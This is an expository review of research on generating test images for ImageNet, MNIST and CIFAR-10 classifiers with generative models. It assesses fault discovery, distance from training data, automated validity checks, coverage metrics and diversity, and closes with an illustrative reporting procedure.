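| Palace, clear sky | Castle, cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, switched on | Monitor, switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, sloping down | Ballpoint pen, sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, handle on right | Cup, handle on left | 15% | 16% |
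| Alp, strong colours | Volcano, weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, tongue in | Golden retriever, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange, with leaves | Lemon, without leaves | 69% | 11% |

The generator may have caused the low figures. Many tests removed the leaves around an orange, but few added leaves around a lemon, probably because BigGAN rarely generates lemons with leaves. The team also suspects that some classifiers learned a different feature from the intended one.

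Dunn and colleagues put the rate for existing methods at zero. For pixel tests this is a sound argument but not a measurement.

However, the experiment lacks a control, because the paper doesn't report how often the same features changed in tests of classifiers without the injected faults. An ordinary network may also associate castles with clouds, and a search that turns alps into volcanoes may dull the colours whichever network it is used on. The 94% would be much weaker evidence if an unaltered classifier gave 60%. Team members also judged the pictures themselves, knowing which feature to look for.

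The search also found at least 200 failures for every pair of classes in EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. These failures had no simple description like "it looks at the sky". The team thinks ordinary networks rely mostly on features that people have no words for.

### Distance from the seed

For all 1,000 seeds measured, the pixel distance between the seed and the finished test exceeded the usual ImageNet limits of 3 under l2 and 16/255 under l-infinity. Many of the l-infinity distances were close to 1 because at least one pixel often changes completely.

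A pixel attack that respects those limits therefore could not have made these tests, which is what the team set out to show. But in pictures this large, even an invisible change can exceed the l2 limit. A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 values, and raising each by one step out of 255 gives an l2 distance of about 3.5.

More importantly, these distances are measured from the seed, which is a generated picture, and not from the training set. Changing an image can raise or lower its distance to the nearest training example by as much as the size of the change, and these changes are large. If a change moves a generated dog across a lawn, the result may be very close to a training photograph of a dog in that position. The 1,000 measurements are therefore evidence of large changes but not of new images.

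### Whether the faults are different

Different tests may still reveal the same fault. A classifier that relies too much on fur texture might fail both a pixel test and a generated one, and one repair would fix both. Dunn and colleagues used this idea to compare the two kinds of test. Adversarial training partly repairs the faults that pixel tests find, so if generated tests find the same faults, adversarially trained networks should do about equally well on both.

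They used two such networks, one by Engstrom and colleagues and one by Wong and colleagues. The tests had been made to fool either EfficientNet or ResNet-50, an older standard network.

| Adversarially trained network | Tests made for | Correct on pixel tests | Correct on generator tests | Generator tests, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | EfficientNet | 56% | 27% | 34% |
| Wong | EfficientNet | 53% | 24% | 30% |
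| Engstrom | ResNet-50 | 36% | 25% | 31% |
| Wong | ResNet-50 | 32% | 22% | 28% |

The last column corrects for tests that no longer show the requested class. Dunn and colleagues estimate that about 80% of generator tests keep their label. If the networks never match the requested label on the other 20%, their accuracy on the valid tests is the raw figure divided by 0.8. The gap for the EfficientNet tests then falls from 29 points to about 22, but the gap for the ResNet-50 tests falls by more than half, from 10 or 11 points to about 5.

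Figures in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) help to interpret the first two rows. What appear to be the same two adversarially trained networks classify only 57.9% and 55.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. So the pixel tests made for EfficientNet hardly reduced their accuracy, while the generator tests did.

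How much the generator's tests lowered the classifiers' accuracy depends on their accuracy on the unaltered seeds, which the 2021 paper doesn't report. If they got only 40% of the seeds right, a fall to 27% would be modest. Some of the classes are also hard to tell apart. For example, a monitor is a kind of screen.

The 80% is also doubtful. It comes from the 2020 experiments and describes changes to all 18 layers, not just the first six. In those experiments, five judges also rejected 53 of about 192 unaltered seeds (28%) for not showing the requested class. If the 2021 seeds were no better, only about 58% of the tests would be valid, and the same adjustment would raise 25% to 43%, above the 36% for pixel tests. That adjustment is surely too large, because the original classifiers had given the requested label to the seeds that people rejected. But the ResNet-50 comparison is too close to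 be strong evidence, so support for the claim comes mainly from the EfficientNet comparison.

### Coarse and fine changes

The 2020 paper has stronger evidence. The team attacked four ImageNet networks separately and measured how much they had to change the generator's activations to make each network give a randomly chosen wrong answer. A more robust network requires a larger change. They started only from pictures that the network classified correctly and the judges accepted.

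| Network | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, adversarially trained | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Wong, adversarially trained | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Adversarial training made networks far more robust to fine changes, such as changes to textures and edges, but about three times less robust to coarse ones, such as changes to shape and setting. If both kinds of change exposed the same weakness, training that reduced it for one would probably not make it worse for the other, so they must expose at least partly different weaknesses. The networks with low scores in the first column aren't simply weaker, because they also have the highest scores in the last column.

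Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely mainly on texture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, so the network relies more on coarse features, including unreliable ones. Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds fits this explanation. On MNIST, adversarial training made no difference to how networks handled coarse changes, perhaps because small digits have few coarse features to vary.

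### New instances of familiar variation

A developer trains a generator to imitate a dataset. If the imitation were perfect, there would be no distribution shift, and generated images of castles would typically be as far from the training set as held-out photographs are. Each image would be new but would vary in ways already found in the dataset.

Searching for failures does change the distribution. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the classifier gets wrong. To find such images, the team kept the generator fixed and searched over its random input. Their loss favours wrong answers from the classifier, keeps the input near a random starting point so that the results vary, and uses a second classifier to encourage images of the intended class.

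Paid workers gave the intended label to 86.6% and 88.8% of the images found this way against two certified MNIST classifiers. The classifiers misclassified all of these images, because the search kept only failures. The generator might draw such digits anyway, but rarely. Collecting them makes rare digits common, as in the test sets of cloudy palaces. This fits Song and colleagues' description of both their attack and ordinary pixel attacks as exploiting covariate shift. The shift comes from the selection and does not necessarily show up in distances to the training set.

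Many of the failures were also specific to one network. The team made digits that fool an adversarially trained network, removed those that people rejected, and tested five other networks on the rest. Those networks got 77% to 95% of them right, compared with 96% to 99.5% of ordinary digits.

Dunn and colleagues change a generator's inner layers, which may go further because it can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. The resulting pictures may still show nothing unfamiliar, and checking this requires a set-level test and people to look at the pictures.

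The injected faults also gave the generator an advantage that a tester may not have. BigGAN was trained on all of ImageNet, including palaces under cloudy skies, while every cloudy scene in the faulty classifier's retraining set was labelled "castle". A developer whose only photographs of palaces have clear skies would train the generator on the same photographs, and it might never generate the cloudy palace that would expose the fault.

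A generator can miss some of the variation even in its own training data. Generative adversarial networks are known for dropping modes, which means they never produce some kinds of picture in the training set. Dunn and colleagues reply that a generator only has to cover enough variation to find some faults. That is a fair defence of the method, but it means that finding no faults doesn't show that the classifier has none.

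### Unrecognisable images and automated validators

Measuring newness by distance to the nearest training example gives bad images high scores, and random static is the extreme case. The squared difference between static and a purely black and white digit averages 1/3 per pixel, so the l2 distance over MNIST's 784 pixels is about √(784/3), or 16. This is roughly four times the average for held-out MNIST images.

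People can reject the static, but their time is expensive, so researchers have built programs called input validators to do it. In *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues compared four validators with human judgement. They generated tests from 100 MNIST digits and 100 pictures from a car's front camera, using five methods on each. Volunteers labelled each digit or said it wasn't one, and judged whether each road scene could plausibly occur in real driving.

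| Validator | What it measures | Agreement with people, MNIST | Agreement with people, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Estimated probability of the pixels | 49% | 62% |
| DAIV | How well a generative model can rebuild the image | 51% | 60% |
| DeepSVDD | Feature distance from the centre of the training data | 69% | 77% |
| DeepKNN | Feature distance to the k-th nearest training image | 72% | 72% |
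| None (accept every test) | Nothing | 84% | 75% |

The last row is calculated from the human labels. People accepted 84% of the digits and 75% of the driving pictures, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them that often. That is more often than all four validators on MNIST and all but one on driving.

DeepKNN is Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method for detecting images from outside the training distribution. Used as a validity check, it treats a large feature distance from the training data as a sign that a test is invalid, although other methods would count the same distance as newness. It rejected 39 of 99 digits that people could still read after a change in lighting. A tester who relied on it would discard many valid tests because they were unusual.

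DeepKNN also accepts bad images. SINVAD, one of the five methods, searches a generative model and produced very blurred driving images. People rejected all 100, but DeepKNN accepted 99. On SINVAD's digits, DeepKNN agreed with people 63% of the time. Blurring moves images closer to the training set in pixel space, and it evidently didn't move these far away in feature space.

Zhang and colleagues then added a validator's score to the objective that guides test generation. The number of tests that people accepted rose by up to 10 per 100 seeds. But the objective now also pulls every test towards the training data, and they didn't measure how this affects the variety of the tests.

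### Invalid tests and coverage

Invalid tests can also make a test set look more thorough. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. It is based on code coverage, a measure from ordinary software testing of how much of a program the tests run.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) gives an example with a small digit classifier of 52 neurons. The first 100 valid tests from one generation tool activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 invalid tests raised the total to 42 neurons and the coverage to 0.808. The coverage score does not distinguish valid tests from invalid ones, so it rose even though the added images were ones the classifier was never meant to handle.

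Across eight classifiers, three tools and four kinds of coverage, invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. One tool produced no valid tests, so all of its comparisons counted towards that 72%. Without that tool, the figure is nearly 60%.

The team also reports that 42% of the tests were invalid on average, as judged by a generative model rather than by people. The same model is behind DAIV, which does badly in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. DAIV accepted 2% of the digits that one tool had partly covered with a small rectangle, while people accepted 96%. Dola and colleagues had classed over 90% of such digits as invalid. They acknowledge that the number of invalid tests depends on the model, and a second model rejected every MNIST test from a tool whose tests the first had mostly accepted. Many of their "invalid" tests were probably readable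 digits, so the 42% is likely to be too high. Their point about coverage still holds, because static can activate neurons too.

### Screening and diversity in a 2026 study

In more recent work, people check the tests that pass an automatic screen. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to look for pictures on the boundary between two classes. Each generator represents a picture as a list of numbers w, called its code. The main search blends the code of another class into the picture's code until the classifier's answer changes.

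The team studied the effect of a setting called truncation, which moves every code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ = 1 changes nothing, and lower values give more typical but less varied pictures. An adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each seed until the seed becomes usable.

The automatic screen compares each test with the picture it started from, using thresholds of 0.95 for SSIM and 0.2 for l2. This favours small changes and doesn't check whether a test is new, because the test is never compared with the training set. The scale of the l2 threshold is unclear. If 0.2 is an ordinary distance on pixel values from 0 to 1, the screen passes only changes far smaller than those in a typical MNIST attack. If it is a root mean square per pixel, an MNIST digit can move by 5.6, which is more than the distance from an average held-out digit to the training set.

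The search target for each setting was 25 tests that passed the screen and changed the classifier's answer. Two assessors then judged whether each test still showed its original class. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between pairs of accepted tests.

| Dataset and setting | Accepted by people | Diversity | Accepted failures per 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no truncation | 44% | 0.194 | 2.2 |
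| MNIST, ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| MNIST, adaptive | 60% | 0.252 | 9.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no truncation | 92% | 0.240 | 5.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ψ = 0.6 | 96% | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adaptive | 88% | 0.214 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10, no truncation | 52% | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ψ = 0.6 | 68% | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive | 52% | 0.421 | 5.1 |

Without truncation, people rejected 14 of the 25 apparent failures on MNIST, all of which had passed the screen. This isn't surprising, since boundary tests are ambiguous by design, but a tester who trusted the screen would have reported more false failures than real ones. The assessors saw the original class and answered yes or no, which probably makes people more lenient than asking them to choose a class. With only 25 tests per setting, differences of a few tests could easily be due to chance.

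The last column, which the team calls the fault rate, is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of seeds. It measures how efficiently the search finds failures, not how many different faults it finds.

Diversity didn't predict this yield. Across seven search settings on CIFAR-10, yield nearly always rose as diversity fell. On MNIST, the adaptive setting had both the highest diversity and the highest yield, and on Fashion-MNIST there was no clear pattern. The study's best yield came from a simpler search that only lowers ψ until the classifier's prediction changes. On Fashion-MNIST, this search found 25 accepted failures from 93 seeds, although it makes pictures more typical.

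These results don't show whether a more diverse set of tests finds more distinct faults, and image diversity may be a poor guide. The castle classifier's 200 tests could show 200 very different buildings and still reveal only one fault, the classifier's reliance on the sky. The classifier could also fail on two nearly identical pictures for different reasons. Counting faults requires some way to decide when two failures have the same cause, such as repairing one and checking whether the other disappears.

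### A reporting procedure

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 pictures for a CIFAR-10 classifier and fixes the set before looking at the classifier's answers. The report could follow these steps. All figures except the held-out average of 9.2 are invented.

1. State the measure. The tester uses l2 distance on pixel values from 0 to 1, searches all 50,000 training images, and names an independent encoder for a second, feature-based distance. The generated pictures average 9.8 under l2. If they started from seeds, their distances from the seeds go in a separate column.
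2. Give the held-out baseline. The same search on 1,000 held-out photographs, without near-duplicates, averages 9.2. The generated picture is the farther one in 58% of pairs, and the rank test used to detect data-copying gives a z of about 6.2. So the generated pictures do tend to be farther away.
3. Check for copies. The tester looks at the 50 closest pairs under each distance, finds four copies and removes them. This search has to include every image used to train the generator. Song and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on the test images as well.
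4. Have people judge validity. Three people who don't know the intended labels choose a class for each picture, or "none of these". The majority agrees with the intended label for 780 of the remaining 996, or 78%. Those 780 average 9.3 from the training set, so most of the extra distance came from pictures that failed this check.
5. Test for a shift. The tester compares the encoder features of the 780 valid pictures with those of held-out photographs in the same class proportions. Only four of 999 random splits give a distance between the sets as large as the real one, which is good evidence of a shift. The tester reports the size of the distance too, and looks at the pictures to find out what has changed.
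6. Report faults separately. The classifier gets 94 of the 780 wrong, or 12%, compared with 5% of held-out photographs. In 60 of the failures the edge of the picture cuts off part of the animal, and the other 34 have no obvious pattern. The tester retrains the classifier on half of the 60 and checks whether it now gets the other half right. If it does, those 60 failures probably count as one fault.

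A search that keeps only failures has a failure rate of 100% by design, so the tester should report how many seeds the search tried and how many valid failures it found.
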